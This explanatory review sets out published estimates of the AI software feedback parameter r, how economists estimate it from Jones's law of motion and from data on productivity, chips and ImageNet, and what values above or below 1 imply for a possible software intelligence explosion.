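# Published estimates of the AI software feedback parameter, r

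## What the feedback parameter measures and how it is estimated

The feedback parameter, r, is a measure from growth economics of how research effort improves technology. Economists call it the returns to research effort. For AI, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the research effort behind it doubles. Efficiency doubles when a program needs half as much computation to reach the same level of performance.

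AI companies are handing more and more of their own research to AI systems. Interest in r comes from a scenario in which they hand over all of it while their stock of computer chips stays the same. Better software then lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, and these improve the software further. In the simplest models, that loop speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. The accelerating case is called a software intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a policy paper with authors from universities, OpenAI and Anthropic, treats the comparison of r with 1 as the main existing analysis of whether diminishing returns would prevent such an explosion.

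Published central estimates of r run from about 0.3, for the US economy as a whole, to about 3.5, for programs that solve a certain class of logic problem. Many of the estimates for AI software are somewhat above 1, though most of their ranges extend below 1. Some of this spread reflects real differences between fields, but much of it comes from how researchers estimate r.

### The Jones law of motion

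Nearly every estimate starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe productivity growth in a whole economy. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of estimation methods, write it like this:

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

A is the level of the technology, here software efficiency, and the left-hand side is its growth rate. I is the research input, which can be measured by researchers, published authors, tests, spending, or some other indicator of effort. The constant θ (theta) sets the overall pace but does not affect whether growth speeds up or slows down.

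The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much the pace of progress increases when more input is used at the same time. Doubling the input multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, so twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast if λ is 1, but only 41% faster if λ is 0.5. The gain is smaller in the second case because researchers duplicate one another's work and get in each other's way, which economists call "stepping on toes".

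The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly further improvement gets harder. If the input stays the same, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes the usual comparison to a pond being fished out. When β is above zero, a research staff of fixed size improves A by a smaller percentage each year. Jones explained the steady growth of real economies by the growing number of researchers.

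The feedback parameter is the ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β. If a laboratory permanently doubles its research input, progress immediately becomes 2^λ times faster. As the software improves, new gains get harder to find, and progress slows to its old pace once A^β has grown by a factor of 2^λ. By then, efficiency A has grown by a factor of 2^(λ/β), which means it has doubled r times. For instance, if λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, r is 2. Progress speeds up by 41%, and efficiency quadruples before progress returns to its old pace.

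### Why the dividing line is one

Full automation closes the loop between A and I. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the survey by the research group where its authors worked, sets out the argument in its simplest form. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the amount of research they do is proportional to how efficiently they run, so I = kA for some constant k. Putting this into the Jones law gives

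(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · k^λ · A^(λ−β)

Everything on the right except A is constant. If λ is larger than β, which is to say r is above 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If the two are equal, the growth rate never changes and progress is an ordinary exponential. If λ is smaller, growth slows. Put another way, a doubling of effort buys r doublings of efficiency, and each of those is now itself a doubling of effort. (The notation varies. Ord gives the letter r to the quantity 1 + λ − β, and Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the condition as a sum, but both put the dividing line in the same place.)

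Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses the law to derive that, when labour is the only input, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. The table shows how far the cases diverge, assuming that λ is 0.5 and the first doubling takes a year.

| r | β | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First five doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
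|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.41 | 12, 17, 24, 34, 48 | about 75 years |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 12, 10.1, 8.5, 7.1, 6 | about 5 years |

At r = 0.5, progress slows but does not stop. It may start very fast, because the first AI systems able to replace human researchers would arrive in huge numbers. Forethought estimates this initial jump separately, with a median of a factor of eight. At r = 2, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many would fit into a little over six years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally. The model stops matching reality at some earlier point. Chan and colleagues add that r must eventually drop below 1 because software will run into computational and physical limits, though nobody knows how far off those limits are.

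The ratio r determines whether software progress speeds up or slows down, but how sharply it does so depends on the difference between β and λ, so a larger r does not necessarily mean faster acceleration. Chan and colleagues work through a case with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, averages of three estimates for different kinds of AI software. Although r is only about 1.4 in this case, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, a sharper acceleration than in the bottom row of the table. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, software progress becomes ten times faster within about 17 months.

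The weak step in the derivation is I = kA. This step is almost arithmetic for the efficiency of running AI systems, because if each AI researcher needs half the computation, the same chips can run twice as many. But existing estimates for AI mostly concern the efficiency of training. More efficient training yields better systems rather than more of them, so Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers grows in proportion to the gain, which they call potentially questionable.

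Research takes computing power as well as labour, because people test new algorithms by running experiments. Epoch AI warns that the simple model makes an explosion look more likely than it is if better software does little to reduce the computing those experiments need. Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* that if sustained progress requires growth in both labour and computing for experiments, the feedback loop cannot sustain itself with computing fixed, whatever the value of λ/β. Forethought instead scales λ down by a factor for labour's contribution to research, which gives a lower, labour-only r. The threshold is still one, but an r measured while labour and computing were both growing is no longer the right value to compare with it.

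### Four ways of estimating r

The Jones law has three unknowns, θ, λ and β. Estimating all three requires data on the growth of A and the course of I over at least three periods, and more if there is random noise. Such data are rare for software, and often the only figure available is average progress over a decade or so. The four methods that Erdil and colleagues compare differ mainly in how they handle this shortage.

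The simplest method is the **growth-rate ratio**, which is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Suppose both have been growing at constant rates. Then the left-hand side of the Jones law is constant, so the right-hand side must be constant too, which requires β times the growth rate of A to equal λ times the growth rate of I. The ratio of the two growth rates is therefore λ/β. Many back-of-the-envelope estimates use this method because it requires only two averages.

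The ratio equals r only if this supposition holds, though. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) derive what happens when it fails. In the symbols used above, the proportional rate of change in A's growth rate is λ times input growth minus β times efficiency growth. The ratio is higher than r when this difference is negative and progress is slowing, and lower than r when the difference is positive and progress is speeding up.

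The error can be large in a young field. Suppose λ and β are both 0.5, so that r is exactly 1. Research input grows at 20% a year, and efficiency starts out growing at 60% a year because the early gains are easy. Under the Jones law, efficiency growth slows to about 27% after ten years, on its way to 20%. Dividing average efficiency growth over the decade by average input growth gives an r of 1.8. Steady input growth does not help much, because the gap between efficiency growth and its long-run rate closes at a rate of only λ times input growth, here 10% a year. Using a different method, Erdil and colleagues similarly find that the ratio works well when inputs keep rising and λ is large, but can mislead when λ is small. For the chess engine Stockfish, they get 2.4 from the ratio and about 0.83 from a full statistical fit, which puts the two estimates on opposite sides of 1.

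Cunningham and colleagues still consider the ratio a reasonable benchmark for AI because algorithmic progress has historically been smooth and steady. They do not expect it to hold if AI systems start to accelerate the research.

**Linear regression** drops the assumption of steady growth. Taking logarithms of the Jones law gives

log(growth rate of A) = log θ − β · log A + λ · log I

and ordinary regression software can then estimate λ and β from a table of past values. The method needs frequent readings, because the approximation is good only over intervals in which the input hardly changes. It also needs A to rise in every interval, since zero and negative numbers have no logarithm. Those two demands pull against each other: the shorter the interval, the likelier it is to contain no progress at all. US productivity fell between 1976 and 1983, and Erdil and colleagues did not use regression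 for it for that reason.

**Maximum likelihood** treats the Jones law as a random process in which research input raises efficiency on average while chance moves it up or down, sometimes in sudden jumps. A computer then searches for the values of λ, β and the noise terms that make the observed history most probable. The method can deal with setbacks and with breakthroughs such as Stockfish's adoption of a neural network in 2020. Erdil and colleagues rate it the best of the four methods when data are plentiful and the model is right. Both conditions matter in practice. Their Stockfish dataset was exceptionally large, with about 255 readings, and they found that seemingly small changes in how the noise enters the equation shift the estimates substantially.

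A full fit can also show whether the chosen input has any visible influence on progress, which the ratio of growth rates cannot. If a model with λ set to zero explains the history about as well, the data give little reason to think that this input drives this output, even though dividing the two growth rates still produces a neat value of r. Erdil and colleagues regard outperforming the zero-λ model as a basic test for any measure of research effort, and report that often no available measure passes it.

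**Bayesian updating** is used when data are scarce. The researcher starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of λ and β, and revises it using the available evidence, even if that is a single average growth rate. Erdil and colleagues chose a deliberately vague prior, under which r had a median of 1 and a 90% interval from about 0.03 to 37.5. After they updated on one data point per field, the top of the interval was between 3 and 13 times the bottom, down from more than a thousand times. Some of this narrowing comes from the assumed model. One data point is not enough to test whether the Jones law fits the field, and Erdil and colleagues also note that their choice of time scale in the prior had a significant effect. These 90% intervals therefore assume that the equation and the measure of input are right.

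### Why r can be known when λ and β cannot

When efficiency and research input have both grown at steady rates, their logarithms rise together along a straight line. λ = 0.5 with β = 0.25 fits such data just as well as λ = 2 with β = 1. Both pairs give r = 2, and no amount of data of the same kind will show which pair is correct.

Real series are rarely that regular, but they come close. Erdil and colleagues give a rule of thumb that if the two logarithms have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of observations for separating λ from β is multiplied by 1 − ρ². For US productivity and the number of researchers, ρ is about 0.974, so 67 years of data provide only about three effective observations. Economists usually assume a value for λ instead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites a β for the US economy of 3.1 if λ is 1, and 2.4 if λ is 0.75. These give almost the same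 r, 0.32 and 0.31. To separate the exponents, researchers need data in which effort and efficiency are less closely correlated, as they are for Stockfish.

The value of r is enough to tell whether progress would accelerate, but not how fast, which also depends on the individual values of λ and β. For example, r is 2 both when λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25 and when λ = 2 and β = 1, but under full automation each doubling takes 84% as long as the last in the first case and half as long in the second. In Chan and colleagues' example, the tenfold acceleration takes 17 months with a λ of 1.40. Ord takes λ to be at most 1, as do Whitfill and Wu and most economists. With λ = 1 and the same r, the acceleration would take about 23 months.

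## Estimates for the whole economy and for computer chips

Data on AI software go back only a decade or two, so forecasters often start from economists' findings on older fields. They usually use *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), co-written by Charles Jones, who devised the law of motion. The paper compares research effort with the progress it produced in the US economy as a whole, and in chips, crops, medicine and individual firms. Effort rose steeply almost everywhere, while progress per unit of effort fell. The paper sets λ to 1 and reports β, so r is 1/β. It ranges from under 0.2 for some crops to about 5 for chips.

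### The US economy

Bloom and colleagues measure research input by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, and removes budget growth that only reflects rising pay. For the whole economy, they measure spending as US investment in intellectual property, as recorded in the national accounts. Erdil and colleagues describe the wage as the average earnings of men with at least four years of college.

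The output is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of economic growth that additional workers and capital do not explain. Bloom and colleagues use official figures from 1950 on and the economist Robert Gordon's estimates for the 1930s and 1940s (*Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, 2019).

They then define research productivity as the growth rate of TFP divided by the number of researchers. With λ at 1, the Jones law makes research productivity proportional to A^(−β), so β is roughly the percentage by which research productivity falls for each 1% rise in A. Between 1930 and 2015, research productivity fell by about 5.1% a year while TFP rose by about 1.65% a year, which gives a β of about 3.1 and an r of about 0.32. With that r, a permanent doubling of US research effort would eventually raise TFP by about 25%.

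Erdil and colleagues checked the estimate using the ratio of growth rates and got a similar answer. From 1948 to 2014, TFP grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15%, a ratio of 0.27. They advise against ever using the original method, because it relies on an approximation that does not always hold and that other methods avoid. However, they estimate that the resulting error in the economy-wide β is only a few percent.

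The wage series is a more serious weakness. As more people went to college, the average graduate may have become less able, so average graduate pay may understate how fast the cost of an equally good researcher has risen. If so, research input grew more slowly than estimated. In their appendix, Bloom and colleagues redo their calculations with wages rising one percentage point a year faster, which lowers the economy-wide β to 2.5 and puts r at 0.40. Using GDP per person in place of wages lowers β to 2.6 and puts r at 0.38.

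None of these corrections brings r close to 1. Estimated as a ratio of growth rates, r would be 1 only if research input had grown as fast as TFP, which rose about 2.5-fold between 1948 and 2014. Measured research input rose nearly thirty-fold over that period.

### Computer chips

Chips are the article's best-known example. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bloom and colleagues find that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Despite this increase, chips have by far the highest r in the article.

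Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Dividing 21 by that number gives an r of about 5. The published β of 0.2 is rounded, so it is compatible with any r between 4 and about 6.7. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the research, says it is odd to be surprised by this trend. It uses a figure of 25 times as many researchers for the next doubling, which it does not consider large given that chips had become some 32 million times as dense.

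An r of 5 did not cause runaway growth in chip density because denser chips did not do chip research. Companies had to keep hiring people to do it, and steady growth in staff produced steady growth in density.

Research input was harder to measure for chips than for the whole economy. Bloom and colleagues collected the research budgets of more than 35 companies and used patents to estimate how much of each budget went to semiconductors. The narrow version counts each company's spending in proportion to the share of its patents that are for semiconductors. The broad version counts all spending by specialists such as Intel and applies the patent share only to conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba. Either version can include or exclude makers of chip-manufacturing equipment.

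The estimate of r also depends on the measure of output. When Bloom and colleagues use the productivity of the semiconductor industry instead of chip density, β rises to 0.3 under both alternative wage series, and r falls to about 3.

### Crops, medicine and firms

The table shows results for the other fields, with the economy and chips for comparison. These results use wages that rise one percentage point a year faster than in the article's main wage series. The main series gives a somewhat lower r in most rows, such as 0.32 instead of 0.4 for the economy.

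| Field and measure of output | Period | Change in research productivity per year | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, TFP | 1930–2015 | −4.1% | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −5.8% | 0.2 | about 5 |
| Semiconductor industry, TFP | 1975–2011 | −4.6% | 0.3 | about 3 |
| US agriculture, TFP, US research | 1970–2007 | −2.7% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| US agriculture, TFP, global research | 1980–2010 | −4.5% | 2.7 | 0.4 |
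| Corn yield, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −8.9% | 6.4 | 0.16 |
| Corn yield, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | −5.2% | 3.8 | 0.26 |
| Soybean yield, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −6.3% | 5.5 | 0.18 |
| Soybean yield, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | −3.4% | 2.9 | 0.34 |
| Wheat yield, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −5.1% | 5.7 | 0.18 |
| Wheat yield, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | −2.3% | 2.6 | 0.38 |
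| Cotton yield, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −2.4% | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Cotton yield, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | +2.3% | −1.7 | none |
| Firms, sales | three decades | −10.1% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Firms, stock market value | three decades | −8.2% | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Firms, employment | three decades | −13.5% | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Firms, sales per employee | three decades | −3.4% | 0.8 | 1.3 |

These values are low because crop yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015 while research spending grew much faster. They also depend heavily on what counts as research. For corn, soybeans and wheat, adding research on protecting crops from pests and disease to research on better seeds raises r by 60% to 120%. For cotton, the same addition makes research productivity rise over the period instead of falling, so the diminishing returns disappear.

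Medicine provides no usable r because Bloom and colleagues measure its output as a count of new drugs rather than a growth rate, and so do not calculate β. They find that the pharmaceutical industry's research effort grew ninefold between 1970 and 2014, while the number of new drugs approved per unit of effort fell by a factor of five. They also mention research suggesting that companies may increasingly be repeating one another's dead ends. In the Jones law, this duplication would mean a low λ, but the calculations for the other fields assume that λ is 1.

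The figures for firms are closest to 1, but they measure technology least directly, because a company can increase its sales by taking customers from a rival without any new ideas.

These fields are not a random sample of technologies. In a passage that Erdil and colleagues quote, Bloom and colleagues explain that they wanted to include many more cases but could not match the research to the results. They thought the falling price of light would have made a good example, but it depended on work on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they did not know how to add up all the relevant research. It is unclear whether fields whose relevant research can be identified have a higher or lower r than usual.

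### Doubts about the research data

Erdil and colleagues fitted the full Jones law, with random noise, to the economy-wide data from the article. Their best estimates were 5.42 for β and 1.33 for λ, which gives an r of about 0.25. This is slightly below the growth-rate ratio of 0.27, as expected for a period when productivity growth slowed.

The exercise mainly showed that the data provide little information about r. Repeating the fit on 100 artificial datasets to test its stability gave a negative λ in six of them, which would mean that more research slows progress down. Without those six, r had a median of 0.25 and a standard error of 0.056. Including them raised the standard error to 17.4. In principle the standard error is infinite, because r is a ratio of two uncertain numbers and the denominator can come close to zero.

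Erdil and colleagues then tested whether research input had any detectable effect on productivity. If it had none, data at least this favourable to an effect would occur about 13% of the time (p = 0.13), so the test does not rule out a λ of zero at the usual significance level. The number of researchers and productivity are closely correlated, which leaves only about three effective observations for separating λ from β. They conclude that anyone who believes a growing research workforce drove US productivity must have reasons other than these data. They extend a similar criticism to the other fields in the article.

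This result reflects weak data and is not evidence that research has no effect. With three effective observations, even a large effect would be hard to detect. There are also good independent reasons to think that λ is above zero, since new technologies rarely appear without anyone working on them. It is less clear that US spending is the right input, because American companies also use ideas from elsewhere.

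Alexey Guzey and colleagues had criticised the choice of input in 2021. According to Erdil and colleagues, Guzey's group argues that the findings do not hold under reasonable changes to the measure of research, above all for Moore's law. They also argue that nobody should use TFP to measure innovation. US productivity fell between 1976 and 1983, for example, but it is hard to believe that the country's technology got worse in those years.

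Bloom and colleagues had already answered part of this in their 2019 appendix, which compares five measures of economy-wide research effort, including counts of researchers in the United States, in all OECD countries, and in the OECD plus China and Russia. The US count closely follows their spending measure, and research productivity falls at least as much with the wider counts. Nintil, a blog on science and technology, also cites a 2020 follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund, who applied the same method outside the United States and again found declining returns.

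These checks make it less likely that the low economy-wide r comes from one badly chosen series. They don't address the problem Erdil and colleagues identified, because another series that rises smoothly also can't show whether research caused the productivity growth.

Guzey's criticism casts doubt on the exact value of r for chips, but the conclusion that r is above 1 is much safer. For r to be as low as 1, the number of chip researchers would have to have doubled as often as chip density did, a roughly three-million-fold increase since 1971. No plausible way of counting researchers would give an increase that large.

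### Other fields as a prior for AI software

A forecaster with weak data on AI software can start with the r of a typical technology and move towards the software estimate only as far as the data justify. Forethought lowers its software estimate for this reason. The choice of typical technology can determine whether the result is above or below 1. Suppose the software data give an r of 1.4, and a forecaster averages the logarithms with three quarters of the weight on software and one quarter on other fields. The result is 0.97 if the US economy, at 0.32, represents the other fields, and 1.9 if chips, at 5, represent them.

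Part of the argument for using the economy-wide figure is regression to the mean. Forecasters study AI software because it has improved unusually fast, and a field chosen for fast progress will usually improve more slowly afterwards. The economy's record covers 85 years and many technologies, including some that boomed and then slowed down. Outside semiconductors, no field in the table has an r far above 1, and most are well below it.

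However, the economy is a strange choice to represent a typical field. TFP combines progress across all industries, roughly in proportion to their size, so even a very large improvement in a small industry barely changes it. Productivity also doubled only twice between 1930 and 2015, compared with once every two years for chips.

The meaning of a doubling also differs between fields. The OECD treats the choice of metric as central to the dispute over the article, and that choice strongly affects r. Chip density quadruples when transistors become half as wide, so someone who measured progress by transistor width instead of density would count half as many doublings from the same research and get an r of 2.5 instead of 5. In the argument about an intelligence explosion, a doubling of AI software has to mean twice as much research from the same chips. No similar requirement determines the unit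 for corn yields or TFP, so there is little reason to expect r to settle around a common value across fields.

Some economic critics also question whether returns fall because of the nature of ideas. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* raises the possibility that ideas have instead become harder to sell, and *Something Is Getting Harder to Find But It's Not Ideas* also disputes that the nature of ideas explains the decline. If much of the decline comes from markets or institutions, forecasters can learn little from it about an AI company improving its own software.

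Chips seem closer to AI software, because in both fields engineers improve a designed product against a measurable target, without waiting for a growing season or a clinical trial. But rapid progress should not itself be the reason for choosing chips. Erdil and colleagues warn against basing a prior on what one already knows about the data, because this counts the same evidence twice, and any estimate of r for software already includes the speed of AI progress. Chips are also a single case, and the one where critics most dispute the research input.

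Some downward adjustment to r still seems reasonable, because fields tend to slow as they mature and there is little data on software. But the figure of 0.32 is a poor guide to how large the adjustment should be, and the economy-wide data are too weak to justify lowering r from above 1 to below 1.

A growth model can also use these figures without treating them as forecasts for software, by giving each industry its own r and letting progress in one help research in the others. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) builds such a model, in which higher output also funds more research. This second feedback loop changes the threshold for explosive growth. In a simple example from Erdil and colleagues, where the economy reinvests part of its output and capital is the research input, growth explodes when r plus the exponent on capital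 in the production of goods exceeds 1. With a conventional exponent of about a third, r would have to exceed only two thirds, which is still about twice the estimate for the US economy.

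## Davidson's reports of 2021 and 2023

The feedback parameter came into AI forecasting largely through Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In a 2021 report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson asked whether AI could make world output grow by more than 30% a year. The report drew on growth models in which ideas get harder to find, but it dealt with the whole economy and gave no value of r for AI software.

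The argument hardly depends on the exact value of r. In the simple model of a reinvesting economy described above, growth explodes when r plus the exponent on capital exceeds 1. If machines replace human labour everywhere, that exponent rises to 1, so any r above zero is enough, even the estimate of about 0.3 for the US economy.

This reasoning depends on a growing stock of machines. When the stock of chips is fixed, the exact value of r matters a great deal. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) uses an r of 1.25 for software research, with a range of 0.8 to 5, and 5.2 for hardware research. The report models how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive work, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of it. Scott Alexander's summary, *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, gives the report's estimate as about three years.

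### From ImageNet to a value of 1.25

The software value starts from a measurement made at OpenAI. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, calculated how much computation it takes to train a neural network as good as AlexNet, which won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. Their target was 79.1% top-5 accuracy, which means the correct label is among the network's five best guesses 79.1% of the time. They trained a series of later networks to this target and counted the arithmetic operations each one required.

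EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. It took half as many operations per pass through the training images and 22 times fewer passes. Over seven years, that is a doubling of efficiency about every 16 months. (A later estimate for computer vision is nine months.)

The figure of 44 depends on some choices about training. Hernandez and Brown note that AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and that stopping it there would have cut the gain to 30. They also smoothed the learning-rate schedule for the later networks, because many had been reaching the target just as the old schedule changed. This often raised measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. If the true gain were a quarter as large, at 11, the final r would be about 0.79 instead of 1.25.

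Davidson took his figures for research input from a dissertation by Tamay Besiroglu, who counted the distinct authors publishing in three subfields of machine learning and weighted them by the average scientific salary in their countries. Adjusted for inflation, input grew by 20% a year in computer vision between 2012 and 2020, 36% in language processing and 42% in research on graphs. Davidson doubted these figures, partly because they looked very high and partly because authors are not necessarily full-time researchers. National salaries are also a poor measure of the quality of newcomers, who are mostly young.

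Doubling every 16 months corresponds to a continuous growth rate of 52% a year. Dividing that by the 20% for computer vision gives about 2.6, which Davidson rounds to 2.5. Computer vision is the natural match for ImageNet, but dividing by the figure for graphs instead would have given about 1.2.

Davidson then halved the 2.5, using reasoning from *Bio Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra's earlier forecast of how much computation advanced AI would need. Cotra expected researchers to be less efficient at reducing the computation needed for something nobody had built before than for ImageNet, where they get quick, clear feedback. Cotra had therefore replaced the 16-month doubling time with one of two to three years, and Davidson made an equivalent cut to r. Davidson adds that progress is probably fastest in the areas of AI where people measure it. A counterargument is that some new algorithms save more computation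 in large training runs than in small ones, so ImageNet could understate progress on the largest systems.

The direction of this correction is easier to defend than its size, because no measurement supports a factor of two in particular. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote most of the description of the framework in Davidson's post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, recommended returning to 2.5 as more consistent with the evidence. In Davidson's model, this change makes AI that can do all cognitive work arrive about three years earlier. The range of 0.8 to 5 includes 2.5 but extends only slightly below 1. Its upper end is four times the central value, while its lower end is about two thirds of it.

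### Cumulative research and the hardware value

Davidson defines r slightly differently from the ratio of growth rates described earlier. Here r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of *cumulative* research, meaning all the research ever done in the field. With λ at 1, the Jones law leads to the same thing. If R is cumulative research, counted from the start of the field, integrating the law gives

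A = constant × R^(1/β)

so each doubling of R doubles efficiency 1/β times. This version has the advantage that it holds even when growth is not steady. However, it requires an estimate of how much research took place before the data begin. Besiroglu's figures are for annual input. If input grew more slowly before 2012, cumulative research grew by less than 20% a year in the period studied, and 2.5 is too low.

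The records for hardware go back much further. Davidson took spending on semiconductor research from Bloom and colleagues, adjusted it for inflation, extended it beyond 2015, and compared it with the amount of computation a dollar buys. The resulting r is 7.1 for 1970–2008 and 4.3 for 2008–2018. Davidson chose 5.2, the value for graphics processors between 2006 and 2022. This is close to the r of about 5 for chip density, a different measure of output, but the two estimates are not independent because they use the same research data.

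A high r has less dramatic consequences for hardware than it would for software. Davidson assumes that physical equipment accounts for 30% of hardware research, so the relevant quantity is 0.7 times 5.2, or about 3.6, which is still far above 1. But new chip designs have no effect until factories make the chips, whereas a better algorithm can run on every existing chip at once.

### Moving r across one

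Davidson explains the threshold with an example in which 1,000 AI researchers take a year to double cumulative research. The next doubling takes twice as much work. If r is 0.8, the better software lets the same chips run about 1,740 researchers, who would need about 14 months. If r is 1.25, the chips can run about 2,380 researchers, who would need about 10 months. Davidson calls the first case a "software fizzle" and the second a "software singularity".

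The table applies the same equation to doublings of software efficiency, with λ set to 1 and a first doubling that takes one month. Davidson considers a first doubling of about this length plausible. He reasons that the first doubling after full automation might take 4 million researcher-years, and that a tenth of the computing used to train the system could run 100 million AI researchers. Those figures give a first doubling of about two weeks rather than a month.

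| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 85 years | about 87,000 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 months | 14 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months | 20 months |
| 1.25 | 0.87 | 5.8 months | 7.2 months |
| 2.5 | 0.66 | 2.9 months | 2.9 months |
| 5 | 0.57 | 2.3 months | 2.3 months |

Even at r = 0.8, software becomes about a thousand times as efficient (ten doublings) in only about two years, so there is no sudden jump at r = 1. The difference between values of r below and above 1 becomes extreme only if progress continues for much longer.

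In the full model, acceleration eventually ends because r falls by a constant amount with each tenfold improvement in software and reaches zero at software's physical limits. If r starts at 1.25, it drops below 1 after a fifth of the tenfold improvements possible before those limits. Davidson very roughly guesses that 12 tenfold improvements would remain once AI could do all cognitive work. On that guess, acceleration would end after about eight doublings if r started at 1.25 and after about 24 if it started at 2.5.

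### Would r still be above one when it matters?

The value of 1.25 describes research by humans in the 2010s. In an appendix, Davidson estimates what r would be once AI has taken over the research. He again starts with ImageNet, but uses the computation needed to run a network instead of to train it, which is more closely related to how many AI researchers can run on a fixed stock of chips. This requirement fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, which gives an r of 2.9.

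Davidson then considers four reasons why this might be too high:

- Research on ImageNet probably grew faster than computer vision as a whole. Raising the growth of cumulative input from 19% to 25% lowers r to 2.2.
- Networks had just begun to use far more computation, so there were easy savings to find. Davidson makes no deduction for this, because the equation already includes diminishing returns and the first fully capable AI systems may offer similar easy savings.
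- Before 2012, few people had much reason to make vision programs efficient. Treating a quarter of the gain as a one-off lowers r to 1.7.
- Software will be closer to its limits by the time AI does the research. A reduction of a third lowers r to 1.1.

The result depends heavily on the last step, and Davidson accepts that a reasonable person could cut r by half or two thirds instead, which would put it at about 0.8 or 0.6. The deductions are guesses, and Davidson remarks that the result matches a gut feeling, so the estimate should not count as independent support for that feeling. The appendix also omits the earlier halving, made because ImageNet is unrepresentative. Applying it as well would lower 1.1 to about 0.55, although the two sets of corrections partly overlap.

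Other data give similar results. Davidson draws on work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on image models, a survey of general algorithms by Yash Sherry and Thompson, and Katja Grace's 2013 study of progress in six areas, including chess and Go.

| Data | r as first estimated | r after deductions |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, computation to run a network | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Image models, tenfold gain every three years | 4 | 1.5 |
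| Typical algorithm, problems with a billion items | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Typical algorithm, problems with a million items | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Six areas studied by Grace | about 7 | about 2.5 |

The estimate in the last row is the weakest because it assumes that software research grew as fast as hardware research. The two rows for general algorithms come from the same survey and differ only in problem size, which Davidson knows of no principled way to choose.

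Considering only efficiency gains, Davidson put the chance of acceleration at about 50%. But AIs doing the research could also use better training methods to make themselves more capable. In experiments with the board game Hex, Andy Jones found that ten times as much training let a program play equally well with 15 times less computation during play. In a simple model based on this trade-off, acceleration requires only that the r for running AI and the r for training it add up to more than 1. The discounted ImageNet values, 1.1 and 1.2, add up to 2.3. Davidson raised the central guess for r to about 3 and the chance of acceleration to 85%. Results from a simple board game are weak evidence for so large a change, though Davidson also relies on other arguments, such as how widely people differ in their ability to do software research.

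### Computing as a hidden cause of progress

All these estimates attribute progress to researchers, although computing power was growing quickly at the same time. If the extra experiments this allowed produced half the gains on ImageNet, the original r would be 1.45 instead of 2.9. Davidson replies that better efficiency also reduces the computation each experiment needs. If each doubling of efficiency takes twice as many experiments as the last, but each experiment needs half the computation, a fixed stock of chips is enough. This argument is weaker for research into more capable systems, whose experiments may not come to need less computation. Because of this, Davidson lowered r from 3 to 2 and the chance of acceleration to 70%.

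Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised the related objection that much algorithmic progress may consist of adapting software to larger computers. If so, researchers with a fixed amount of computing power would soon run out of improvements until they got more, and r would be lower than the historical record suggests.

Christiano and the researcher Carl Shulman commissioned a test of this idea using the 1998 chess program Fritz and the 2021 version of Stockfish. If the objection is right, the newer program should have a larger advantage on modern hardware than on old hardware. On modern hardware, its advantage in playing strength was slightly smaller, at about 800 rating points instead of 1,000, but it saved more computation, about 500-fold instead of 100-fold. Davidson called the result ambiguous and lowered his estimate of the chance of acceleration only to 65%. The second comparison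 supports Christiano and seems more relevant, because r measures efficiency.

After these changes, Davidson had two central values, 1.25 in the model and about 2 in the appendix. The appendix value includes gains in capability and refers to a later time. Davidson returned to the question in 2025 as a co-author of Forethought's paper.

### The penalty for parallel research

The calculations so far set λ to 1, but Davidson's best guess is about two thirds, and the online version of the model uses 0.7. At 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 62% faster.

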